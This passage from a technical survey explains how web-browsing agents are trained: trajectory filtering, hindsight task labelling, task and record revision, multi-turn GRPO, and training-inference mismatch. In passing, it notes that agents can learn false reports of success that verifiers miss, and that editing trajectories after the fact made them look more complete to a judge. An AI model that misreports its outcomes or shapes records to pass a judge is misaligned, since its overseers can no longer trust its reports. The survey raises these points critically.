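Pandya and colleagues trace this procedure to two methods for teaching models to reason. In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) samples many solutions to each mathematics problem and keeps the distinct correct ones. Both methods train a model on its own solutions, whereas most browsing projects train on trajectories from a stronger model.

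Removing duplicates matters because the filter favours easy tasks. With four attempts per task, a task the teacher solves 90% of the time supplies 3.6 successful trajectories on average, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies 0.4. Extra solutions to the same task also seem to add little to training. In *Terminal-Universe*, a project on command-line tasks, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) doubled a training set of about 17,600 trajectories in different ways. Adding a second solution to every task raised the score from 53.2% to 53.9%, while adding the same number of trajectories from new environments raised it to 56.0%.

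The share of data kept after filtering varies widely. Lù and Reddy kept 77% of attempts. *HYWE* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 25,662 tasks that mix web search with page operation and kept 3,735 trajectories, about one in seven. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected one attempt on each of 203,238 websites, and about 30% of the steps passed its filters.

Some filters also examine the task. The filter in *UI-Mate* (2026) first rejects tasks that are ambiguous, impossible or already complete. It then splits the instruction into separate results and requires evidence for each, which can come from any point in the attempt.

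The choice of teacher can matter more than the amount of data. Lù and Reddy found that Gemini 3 Pro completed 69% to 85% of their tasks, depending on the site, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash completed 17% to 53%. Flash produced more examples (22,707) because its failed attempts ran longer, but students trained on its data did substantially worse. That count apparently includes failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't separate the teacher's skill from the effect of filtering.

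Wu and colleagues give a cleaner example, though not from the web. They trained a model on 35,800 existing trajectories from various agents, and its average score fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. They then had a stronger teacher solve the tasks recovered from those trajectories again in rebuilt environments. Training on the same number of these new trajectories raised the score to 52.1%. They did not filter either set by success.

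### Echoverse's supervised result

For Echoverse, GPT-5.4 attempted tasks in all twelve environments, and 21,009 trajectories, containing 404,814 actions, passed the database checks. Pandya and colleagues used these trajectories to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The starting model in the table had been trained only enough to use the browser actions.

| Test set | Starting model | Student | GPT-5.4 |
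|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 76.6% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| Date pickers, types seen in training | 60.0% | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| Search filters, types seen in training | 76.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Search filters, new types | 62.8% | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| Mail | 64.2% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| Music streaming | 35.9% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| Calendar | 13.6% | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| Forum | 20.4% | 62.0% | 88.7% |
| Health billing | 15.2% | 61.6% | 78.4% |
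| Machine-learning platform | 6.5% | 56.0% | 80.6% |
| Code hosting | 16.8% | 52.5% | 74.3% |
| Date pickers, new types | 34.0% | 52.0% | 94.7% |
| Team chat | 8.6% | 46.7% | 76.2% |
| Lodging marketplace | 20.5% | 37.6% | 50.4% |
| **Average** | **36.5%** | **67.1%** | **80.7%** |

The student equalled or beat its teacher on four of the fourteen sets. This is possible because it trained only on the teacher's successes. If a teacher succeeds three times in four, the student can learn to repeat the successful behaviour more consistently than the teacher does.

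The student fell furthest behind on unfamiliar date pickers, where it scored 52.0% against 94.7%. Only the two test sets with new types of control tested it outside the environments it had practised in, so the average mostly measures how well it learned the practice environments. Its gains on live sites were much smaller.

### Exploring first and describing the task afterwards

A teacher model wastes attempts on tasks that turn out to be impossible. *NNetNav* (2024) avoids this through hindsight labelling, in which an agent explores a website without an instruction and a language model then writes an instruction that fits what the agent did.

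Suppose an agent exploring the hotel site from the start of this report opens the room list, sets the guest count to two and sorts by price. The labelling model might describe this as "Find the cheapest room for two guests", and the record of those actions becomes a demonstration of that task. If the agent instead opens the privacy policy, returns to the front page and clicks the logo, no sensible instruction fits its actions, so the system stops exploring in that direction. This pruning relies on the idea that any complex instruction consists of smaller parts that a person could also describe.

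NNetNav collected about 10,000 demonstrations from 15 live and 5 self-hosted websites. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these demonstrations scored 1.7 to 2.2 points higher on WebArena and WebVoyager than GPT-4 did without such training.

*Go-Browse* (2025) also explores first, but it writes each task before an agent attempts it. The system keeps a graph of the pages it has found and a list of those still to explore. On the hotel site, it might find the page of existing bookings while exploring the front page. Later it starts from that page, and an agent proposes a task such as cancelling a reservation. A feasibility checker tests the proposal, other agents attempt the task, and a reward model judges the results. Starting from known pages saves the steps needed to reach them and lets the system cover parts of a site that an agent starting from the front page might miss.

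Whether the task is written before or after the trajectory also affects verification. Lù and Reddy point out that only a task written in advance can come with a hint for the judge, such as the name of a file that should exist afterwards. Their judge model receives these hints, but the teacher and the student don't. A hindsight label comes with no independent statement of what should have happened, so the judge can only check whether the description fits the recorded trajectory.

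### Branching from an existing trajectory

*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a few demonstrations that people have checked. Its tasks come from desktop applications rather than websites, but the method would apply to any environment that can return to an earlier state.

Strong agents produced candidate solutions for each of 168 tasks. Annotators rejected any that missed part of the instruction, took obvious detours or caused harm, and kept the shortest of the rest. GPT-5.1 then picked three to five branch points in each remaining solution, where the screen had changed enough to make new tasks possible.

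In one example, the agent opens the file manager, goes to the Downloads folder and selects a report. From there, it could attach the report to an e-mail, rename it or move it to a project folder. The system replays the demonstration up to that point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then carries out one of these new tasks. The trajectories all begin with the same clicks, but the reason for selecting the file differs. A model therefore rewrites the reasoning for the shared steps to match each task, and drops a step if it can't find a reason that fits.

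The system can also change the task during the attempt. If the agent selects font size 19 when the task says 20, a model can rewrite the task to say 19. At the end, another model summarises what the task was, and a verifier checks the final screen against that summary. This produced 1,777 trajectories, which averaged 17 steps and cost $0.47 each.

Wei and colleagues had people audit 100 trajectories that had passed the ANCHOR verifier. The annotators, who did not see the verifier's verdicts, judged 87 of them successful. With a sample this size, the true figure could plausibly lie between 79% and 92%. The team describes most of the other 13 as borderline. Because every sampled trajectory had already passed, the audit can be used to estimate how many failures remain in the training data, but not how many successes the verifier rejected.

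An 8-billion-parameter model trained on ANCHOR's trajectories scored 20.6% on the OSWorld tasks used for testing. When trained on the same number of trajectories from other sources, it scored 17.8% with tasks that a model had proposed from an initial screenshot and 16.4% with human demonstrations. It scored 16.8% without training. The percentages imply 214 test tasks, so ANCHOR's lead over the model-proposed tasks is six tasks.

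### Revising the task and the record

*SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) writes tasks in advance and revises a task if it mentions something that doesn't exist on the website, if it lacks a necessary detail, or if the agent has stopped making progress.

Suppose the task is to book a room with a sea view, and the hotel has none. The agent searches the room list and opens two descriptions before the system detects the conflict. GPT-4.1 changes the task to booking a room with a garden view, and the agent continues. The finished trajectory begins with a search for a sea view, which the new task doesn't mention. A model then reviews the whole trajectory and can delete such steps, swap the order of two independent steps, or discard the trajectory. It left about 59% of the trajectories unchanged.

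Task revision and trajectory clean-up helped much more together than separately. On 226 WebArena tasks, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 20.8% with both, 16.8% with task revision alone, and 15.9% with trajectory clean-up alone or with neither. Each trajectory cost $0.13, compared with $0.22 for Explorer, an earlier system that revises the task at every step. Explorer changed the task an average of 8.6 times per attempt, and 68% of its attempts ran out of steps.

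SynthAgent's completion rate calls for more caution. GPT-4.1 judged 96.5% of the final trajectories to be complete, compared with 73.8% before clean-up. But clean-up happens after the browser session, so it can't change what the agent achieved, and the model discarded fewer than 1% of the trajectories. Most of the increase must therefore come from the edits making the records look more complete to the judge.

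In *SynWeaver*, Wang, Hao and Yang (2026) revise the task and the record together during the attempt. They argue that if only the task can change, it gradually turns into a description of the agent's steps instead of a request a person might make. In their example, the agent has to find a review that doesn't exist. A stronger model changes the task to one the site supports, deletes steps that no longer belong, and rewrites the reasoning in those that remain.

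On the same tasks, joint revision retained 99.5% of trajectories, compared with 90.6% for separate revision, and lowered the cost from $0.091 to $0.085. A student trained on 822 SynWeaver trajectories completed 19.9% of the 226 WebArena tasks. This was seven more tasks than a student trained on 1,000 SynthAgent trajectories, which completed 16.8%.

If the system can change a task to fit the teacher's attempt, it can turn many failures into successes, so a high retention rate doesn't mean that the teacher completed the original tasks. These examples can still be useful, but the tasks drift towards those that are already easy for the teacher.

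### Calculating the path

*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates trajectories without having a teacher attempt tasks. It first describes a website as a finite-state machine, which is a list of possible states and rules for moving between them. A state consists of the current page and the values that matter on it. Each action has an effect and a precondition that determines when it is allowed.

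A tiny hotel site shows how this works. It starts on the search page with no dates and one guest. The agent can choose the dates, set the guest count to two, or press search, but search requires dates. The goal is a results page for two guests on those dates. A program explores this machine by breadth-first search, trying the shortest paths first:

- After one action, the site has either the dates or two guests.
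- After two actions, it can have both, or it can show results for one guest.
- After three actions, it can show results for two guests, which is the goal.

Two shortest paths reach the goal, because the dates and the guest count can come in either order. A coding agent builds a real web page from the same specification, and each action in the machine corresponds to particular clicks and keystrokes. A program replays every path in a browser and discards any with a failed step. A language model then writes an instruction for the path. The replay proves that the path works, but not that the instruction describes it correctly.

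The team built 29 sites and obtained 11,663 trajectories. Specifying the sites cost $57.10, building them $52.26, writing the instructions $65.84 and writing reasoning for the steps $272.17. The total was $447.37, or about 4 cents per trajectory. But many trajectories were alternative paths for the same task, like the two above, and the team kept only one per task for training, which left 1,215 at about 37 cents each.

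After training on steps from these trajectories and on examples of locating page elements, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on nine WebVoyager sites rose from 5.6% to 27.4%. The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so the result shows that the data are useful but not how well a student model would learn by imitating them.

### Whether filtering pays

Discarding failed trajectories leaves less training data, and a failed attempt by a strong teacher can still contain many sensible steps. Several projects have trained students both on all trajectories and on only the successful ones.

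| Comparison | Unfiltered | Filtered | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, simpler terminal tasks | 56.0% | 56.4% | Fewer trajectories (25,400, down from 35,100) |
| Wu and colleagues, harder terminal tasks | 53.2% | 55.4% | Fewer trajectories (3,500, down from 7,100) |
| Lù and Reddy, WebArena | 37.0% | 41.5% | Fewer trajectories (2,322, down from 2,999) |
| Tang and colleagues, Online-Mind2Web | 24.0% | 33.3% | Reasoning rewritten |
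| Wang and colleagues, WebArena subset | 14.6% | 19.9% | Flawed trajectories repaired |

The terminal experiments are the most carefully measured, with six test runs per model. The simpler tasks involve one software project, and the harder ones require the agent to carry over a feature from a second project. On the simpler tasks, the teacher succeeded 72% of the time, and removing its failures from the training data made almost no difference to the trained model's score. On the harder tasks, the teacher succeeded 49% of the time, and removing its failures raised the score by 2.2 points with about half the trajectories. Scores varied by two to three points between runs, so this gain is only suggestive. Training on the unfiltered harder data also raised the model's score above its starting 46.2%.

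Lù and Reddy's experiment is the closest equivalent on web tasks. Their filter removed 23% of the trajectories and raised the score by 4.5 points, which is about 17 of the 381 tasks. With that many tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The measured gain is still larger than the one on the simpler terminal tasks, where the share of failures was similar.

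The BrowserForge and SynWeaver gains are larger still, but they don't isolate the effect of filtering. Tang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the reasoning in a single style, and SynWeaver's final check repairs many trajectories before it rejects any. The BrowserForge result shows that a large set of raw attempts can be useless for training, since the model scored 25.7% before training and 24.0% after training on uncleaned data.

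The evidence for filtering individual steps is weaker. When Wei and colleagues turned off ANCHOR's step filters, the scores of three models fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points, which amounts to one, two and three tasks.

These results support filtering, especially when the teacher fails often. Training on the filtered set worked at least as well as training on the full one, and it takes less compute.

### What the student doesn't learn

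The student learns to repeat mistakes that the verifier misses, such as false reports of success. Even a trajectory that the verifier correctly judges successful can be a poor example, because the teacher may have reached the right result by luck after faulty reasoning. *ClawTrack* (2026) therefore requires both a correct outcome and an average step-quality score of at least 0.65.

Editing the teacher's reasoning may also train the student to make decisions without enough evidence. In HYWE, a controller that knows the plan for each task gives the teacher feedback during the attempt. Afterwards, a model rewrites any reasoning that reveals this help, but leaves the decisions unchanged. The student then sees good decisions without all the information that led to them.

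The teacher's ability also limits what the data can cover, because a task that the teacher never completes provides no example to learn from. SynWeaver describes its student as inherently bounded by its teachers, although Echoverse shows that a student can score higher than its teacher on tests.

Pandya and colleagues consider the lack of examples of recovery from mistakes the most serious limit. A trajectory without mistakes never shows an agent noticing a wrong turn and undoing it. If a student chose correctly at 95% of steps, independently, it would avoid mistakes only 38% of the time over 19 steps, the average length of Echoverse's training trajectories. The rest of the time, it would reach situations that its training data may not cover.

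Training data can include examples of recovering from mistakes. ANCHOR excludes a mistaken click from the training targets but keeps the later steps that correct it, so the student practises the correction without imitating the mistake. Wu and colleagues created coding sessions in which a simulated user reports what went wrong and the teacher tries again. About 70% of the 3,079 sessions they kept contain a failure that the teacher later repaired. Adding these sessions raised the score on a benchmark of successive coding requests from 18.4% to 21.0%.

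The teacher's failed attempts show only the teacher's mistakes. According to Pandya and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter student misreads plainly visible controls, keeps clicking on elements that never respond, and stops early on pages it hasn't understood, while its teacher, GPT-5.4, rarely makes these mistakes. Keeping GPT-5.4's failed attempts would not help with them, so examples of how to recover have to come from the student's own attempts.

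## Training by reinforcement learning on the final outcome

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on its own attempts, including its mistakes and recoveries. The methods in this section use only an outcome reward.

### Imitating the agent's own successes

In the simplest version, the agent attempts a batch of tasks, the trainer keeps the successful rollouts and trains the agent to reproduce them, and the updated agent attempts the next batch. Bai and colleagues trained their WebGym agent this way. Their method looks for the weights that maximise the average, over tasks and rollouts, of

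R(τ) × Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where R(τ) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is the objective of supervised fine-tuning, applied to the agent's own fresh successes.

The method raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each from a different website excluded from training. GPT-4o scored 27.1% on the same tasks, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300.

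Part of that gain depended on details of the rollouts. The agent could no longer see old pages, so it had to write an updated memory in every response, and training helped much less without this memory. The team also removed any step that left the screenshot unchanged, even from successful rollouts, because imitation would otherwise reinforce useless actions such as repeated clicks on the same button. Finally, the team cut the step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30. This raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%, perhaps because the remaining successes were more direct.

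### What failures add

Imitation can't single out a bad action and make it less likely. Like any method that keeps only successful attempts, it also favours tasks the agent already does well. Bai and colleagues expected learning from failures to improve their results, but left it out because training was more stable without it.

Yang and colleagues trained two copies of the same warm-started agent on live sites. One imitated its own successes, and the other used GRPO, which also learns from failures. The imitating agent earned competitive training rewards at first, but its success rate on test tasks fell steadily to below 30%, while the GRPO agent's rose above 50%. The imitation run also lacked the filter that discards groups with identical rewards, so learning from failures may not explain the whole difference.

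Imitation did work in WebGym, though, possibly because WebGym's agent rarely practised the same task twice, while the OpenWebRL agent repeated a much smaller set. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) used imitation instead of GRPO for one of its two student models because it was more stable. Imitation raised that model's score on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, from 57.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 65.0%.

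### Multi-turn GRPO, term by term

To raise the expected reward, a trainer can move the model's weights in the direction

R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

averaged over many rollouts. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the change in the weights that makes action aₜ more probable. If failures earn 0, they drop out, and the result is imitation of successes.

Subtracting a fixed number *b* from every reward leaves the average update direction unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices (making some actions more probable makes others less so). Each rollout then makes its actions more likely if its reward is above *b* and less likely if its reward is below *b*. If *b* is close to the agent's average reward on the task, the updates also vary less from batch to batch.

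GRPO estimates that average by running the agent several times on the same task. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Multi-turn GRPO assigns the same advantage to every response in a rollout, from the first click to the final answer. The algorithm has no information about which step decided the outcome.

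A rollout's record also contains text the agent didn't write, such as the task, page descriptions and messages from the browser. The trainer gives each token a mask *m*, which is 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 otherwise. Without the mask, the update would also train the model to predict the contents of web pages.

Trainers often use the same batch of rollouts for more than one update. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the rollouts, so GRPO tracks the change for each token with a ratio:

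ρ = the token's probability under the current model ÷ its probability when the agent wrote it

The objective for one token is then

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.28 with 1.28. Suppose the agent wrote a token with a probability of 0.50. If the rollout succeeded, updates can raise that probability until it reaches 0.64, after which the token stops contributing. If the rollout failed, updates can lower it to 0.40. These are the limits that Yang and colleagues used. Wei and colleagues' WebAgent-R1, described below, used 0.8 and 1.2. A higher upper limit gives unlikely actions more room to become common, which helps keep the agent's behaviour varied.

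The OpenWebRL objective combines these parts:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ [ Σₖ mᵢₜₖ × min(ρᵢₜₖAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜₖ, 0.8, 1.28) × Aᵢ) ÷ Σₖ mᵢₜₖ ]

Here *i* indexes rollouts, *t* indexes the agent's responses within a rollout, and *k* indexes tokens within a response. The formula averages over the tokens in each response, sums these averages over the responses in each rollout, and then averages over the rollouts in the group.

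### Two successes in eight

Suppose the agent attempts the hotel booking eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

All eight rollouts begin by clicking the arrival field. The two successful ones set the guest count to two. So does one of the failures, which then picks a room above the price limit. The other five failures search with the default of one guest. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that contain each step shows roughly how the update treats it:

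| Step | Rollouts that contain it | Total under imitation | Total under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the arrival field | All eight | +2 | 0 |
| Setting the guest count to two | Two successes, one failure | +2 | +2.89 |
| Searching with one guest | Five failures | 0 | −2.89 |
| Choosing a room above the limit | One failure | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO leaves the shared first step unchanged and reinforces the step that separates most successes from most failures. It does not require scoring individual steps, but it needs several rollouts to compare. One rollout set the guest count correctly and then chose the wrong room, so its correct step also got an advantage of −0.58. If no other rollout had set the guest count correctly, the update would have discouraged the right action. Amazon AGI Lab warns that penalizing correct steps in this way can suppress useful skills, and recommends partial credit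 for intermediate progress where the verifier can provide it.

The advantages also depend on how hard the task is. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

### Where implementations differ

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always completes. Without the division, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 1.75 for a task with one success and 4 for a task with four successes. With it, they add up to 5.3 and 8. The division therefore raises the harder task from 44% to 66% of the weight of the evenly balanced one.

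The extra weight is useful if the rare success is real, but the division amplifies the error if the judge has passed a failed attempt by mistake. In OpenWebRL's groups of five, a single false positive alongside four failures gets an advantage of +2, the highest value possible. In experiments by Vattikonda and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation seemed to help models with little supervised training, and the benefit shrank as supervised training increased.

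Researchers also disagree about whether to divide each rollout's total by its number of steps. WebAgent-R1 does this, but Yang and colleagues don't, arguing that it would weaken the signal from hard tasks, which take more steps. Amazon AGI Lab recommends some form of normalisation to keep long failures from dominating the update.

In the hotel example, if the two successes take 10 steps each and the six failures take 15, the successes contribute 2 × 10 × 1.73 = 34.6 and the failures contribute 6 × 15 × 0.58 = 52. The update then puts more total weight on discouraging the steps in failures than on encouraging those in successes. Dividing by length restores the balance, but each step in a long success then counts for less than each step in a short one. OpenWebRL's limit of 15 steps in the first stage of training keeps the imbalance fairly small.

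Some teams subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. This penalty is a small number β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities differ. The penalty can protect general abilities that the task reward doesn't measure, but it also slows learning. WebAgent-R1 used a β of 0.001. Yang and colleagues left the penalty out. So did Vattikonda and colleagues, who found in early tests that it slowed training, required extra compute and did not improve performance.

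### WebAgent-R1

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied multi-turn GRPO to agents that read a page's HTML on WebArena's self-hosted sites. The agents first trained on demonstrations from hand-written scripts, then practised on 647 tasks with WebArena's rule-based checks as the reward.

On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 6.1% initially, 20.0% after the warm start and 33.9% after reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 8.5% to 44.8%, just above WebRL's 42.4%. The Llama run began from a checkpoint that the WebRL team released, so some of its score may come from WebRL's earlier training.

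The average hides large differences between sites. On the code-hosting site, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score from 16.7% to 53.3%. On the forum, the model's score fell from 42.1% to 26.3%, but this is a loss of only three tasks because the forum had so few.

Without a warm start, reinforcement learning made the smaller model slightly worse, because the model often wrote incomplete actions and so rarely earned a reward. Adding long written reasoning to the warm start raised the success rate before reinforcement learning to 24.5%, but lowered the final rate to 30.3%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the fixed reasoning patterns left the agent less room to explore.

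### OpenWebRL's recipe and results

Yang and colleagues showed that a similar method also works with screenshots and live websites. Their main starting model was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, and training had three stages:

1. The team trained the model on 412 successful trajectories from a much larger model, going through the set three times. They kept the shortest success for each task and limited the number per website, which left 70 sites.
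2. The agent practised on about 2,200 tasks for 90 rounds, with at most 15 steps per rollout. Each round collected rollouts until it had 48 groups of five with mixed rewards, and then made two passes over them.
3. The agent practised for another 50 rounds with at most 30 steps.

The 90-round stage took about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. The team collected about 54,000 rollouts in training. Even if that figure covers both stages, they needed only 33,600 for the updates, so more than a third went unused.

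The table gives official success rates on live sites, with at most 30 steps per task.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B starting model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| 4B after warm start | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| 8B starting model | 61.3% | 38.7% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
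| 8B after warm start | 66.2% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 67.0% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| Teacher (235B) | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

Reinforcement learning contributed more than the warm start at both model sizes, and both agents finished with higher scores than their teacher. The larger model's initial lead of almost nine points nearly disappeared. Yang and colleagues removed training tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks but didn't filter by website, so these results, unlike those from WebGym's test, don't measure performance only on unfamiliar sites.

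Training also shortened the agent's average attempt on Online-Mind2Web from 14.0 steps to 8.9, although individual responses got longer. The extra text appeared mainly in steps where the agent reviewed what it had tried, diagnosed an obstacle, planned another attempt or checked the task's conditions. Given four independent attempts per task, the agent succeeded at least once on more than 90% of tasks. Many of the remaining failures are therefore on tasks that the agent can complete, but not reliably.

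### Which parts of the recipe mattered

A warm start helped most on hard tasks. On the hardest Online-Mind2Web tasks, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 22.3 points with a warm start and 2.3 points without one.

When the warm start used 1,900 trajectories instead of 412, the agent began relatively strong but soon stopped improving, and it finished lower than the agent that started with 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that too much imitation makes a model less able to change. The larger set was also less carefully selected, so the experiment doesn't show whether its size or its quality caused the problem.

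The team then varied the rollout length and the information the agent received. All the runs in the lower half of the table used 15-step rollouts, so the fair comparison is with the 15-step run.

| Training run | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe (15 steps, then 30) | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| 10 steps throughout | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 steps throughout | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
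| 30 steps throughout | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| Two screenshots instead of one | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| No text feedback from the browser | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| No record of earlier reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Ten steps were too few for the longer tasks. Starting with 15 steps and then allowing 30 gave the best result, but most of its advantages over a fixed limit of 15 or 30 steps are small. On DeepShop, which has 150 tasks, a difference of 0.7 points is one task. The 30-step stage also adds 50 rounds of training, which may account for some of the gain.

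The browser's messages can contain information that a screenshot may not show, for example that the page didn't scroll or that a field contains different text from what the agent typed. Removing these messages lowered performance by between 5.2 and 8.0 points.

Removing the agent's earlier reasoning lowered performance far more. On Online-Mind2Web, the resulting agent scored 41.3%, below the 47.0% of the warm-started agent that had its reasoning but no reinforcement learning. Adding a second screenshot did not consistently improve results, and it raised training compute from about 240 GPU hours to 400.

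Training worked best with two passes over each batch. With one pass, the agent learned slowly. With three, training rewards stayed high, but success on test tasks peaked early and then declined.

### Dividing compute between supervised and reinforcement learning

A warm start takes extra compute because a large teacher model has to generate the demonstrations, including failed attempts that the trainer discards. Vattikonda and colleagues measured how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on demonstrations from a 70-billion-parameter one and switched to GRPO at different points.

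Switching early, but not immediately, worked best. On MiniWoB++, the combination matched the best result of supervised fine-tuning alone with about 55% of the compute. The table shows success on new versions of the practised tasks and on tasks the student had never practised.

| Training | MiniWoB++: new versions | New tasks | WorkArena: new versions | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
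| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Supervised only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Both | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

On new WorkArena tasks, adding reinforcement learning gained only 2.4 points, which is too close to the margin of error to count as an improvement. The student never solved 14 of WorkArena's 33 tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's limits and to the lack of rewards on those tasks.

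The best settings depended on the warm start. The researchers tried 1,370 combinations of settings and repeatedly resampled the results to estimate which settings were reliably better. Favouring tasks of medium difficulty helped a model with no warm start but hurt one that had already been through supervised training. This complicates the case for the difficulty samplers in the section on selecting tasks.

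These proportions may not apply to live sites. Most MiniWoB++ tasks take two to five steps, and the comparison counts the models' computation but not the time spent waiting for browsers. It would therefore understate the resources that reinforcement learning needs when pages are slow.

### Mismatch between rollout and training software

Trainers usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights but run the calculations differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that the two programs can therefore assign different probabilities to the same next token. In effect, the rollouts come from a slightly different agent than the one being updated.

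Most of these differences are tiny, but a few can ruin a training run. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens to which the rollout program gave a probability above 0.4 and the training program only about 0.01. A single such token was often enough to trigger a collapse. In the mathematics experiments of *Beyond Precision* (2026), accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow.

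The usual correction multiplies each token's update by

k = probability in the training program ÷ probability in the rollout program

For the LongCat-Next token, *k* is 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 0.025, so the token's influence on the update falls to a fortieth. If the two probabilities were swapped, *k* would be 40, and one token could dominate the update. Trainers therefore often cap *k*, which makes the updates steadier but slightly biased.

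*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single cap is too loose for tokens the model is confident about. It uses a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where *p* is the token's probability in the training program and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, the cap is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. This variable cap gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested.

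None of these three experiments involved browsing, but Amazon AGI Lab reports the same problem in web agents, where small differences can accumulate over long episodes. It recommends using the same numerical precision in both programs and applying a capped correction. Yu and colleagues note that their correction, which treats each token separately, takes the earlier text as given. It therefore doesn't account for the different pages that a different earlier click would have opened.

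### Slow episodes

Rollouts already take up most of the training time, and a simple system makes them slower than necessary. It runs a group of browsers in step, so every browser waits for the slowest page before the model chooses the next actions. As a result, the processors alternate between being overloaded and idle.

Bai and colleagues let each browser continue as soon as its page was ready. With 64 processors for the browsers, this cut the time for 1,800 rollouts from 264 minutes to 48.6. Yang and colleagues also let the agent issue several actions in one response. For example, the agent can click a search box, type a query and press Enter in a single response, which saves two calls to the model.

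Some trainers go further and update the model while slow rollouts are still running. Those rollouts come from an older version of the agent, which adds to the mismatch. Another way to limit the wait is to set a time limit on each rollout, which OpenWebRL sets at ten minutes. But if long tasks reach the limit more often, the agent gets fewer chances to learn from completing them.

### Crashes counted as failures

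Like a blocked page, a browser crash that counts as a failure can discourage correct actions. Scoring crashes this way does the most harm on tasks the agent usually completes. If seven of eight attempts succeed and the eighth crashes, the crashed attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

OpenWebRL records why each rollout ended and can exclude those interrupted by infrastructure failures. These rollouts should also be left out of the group's average reward, since they would otherwise lower it and inflate the advantages of the other rollouts. The system also retries failed page loads and can stop using sites that are repeatedly unreachable.

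These problems are common on live sites. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by their trained agent and attributed 51 to access and environment problems, and only 27 to poor reasoning or losing track of the task's conditions. In *RMSWeb*'s breakdown of failures, about 7% were crashes, timeouts or faults in the evaluation, and another 10% were blocked access or technical obstructions.

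A trainer shouldn't exclude every obstructed attempt, however, because agents can respond to an obstacle well or badly. In one RMSWeb example, a security check blocked two attempts to research selling a car through Carvana. In one attempt, the agent continued by opening a different search engine, while in the other it only wrote a planning file. Discarding both attempts would have prevented the agent from learning which response was better.

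## Rewarding individual steps in long episodes

With only an outcome reward, GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. In a fifty-turn episode, one late mistake can therefore penalise dozens of good turns.

*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* found that in 42–49% of failed attempts at WebArena's 812 tasks, the agent got stuck midway and repeated actions that made no progress. These agents were often close to a solution.

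Step rewards could show the agent which turns helped, but the value of a single action is hard to judge. *AgentPRM* (2025) points out that web actions are not clearly right or wrong, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back and lose little. An action's value may also depend on what happens several turns later.

### Milestones in the state check

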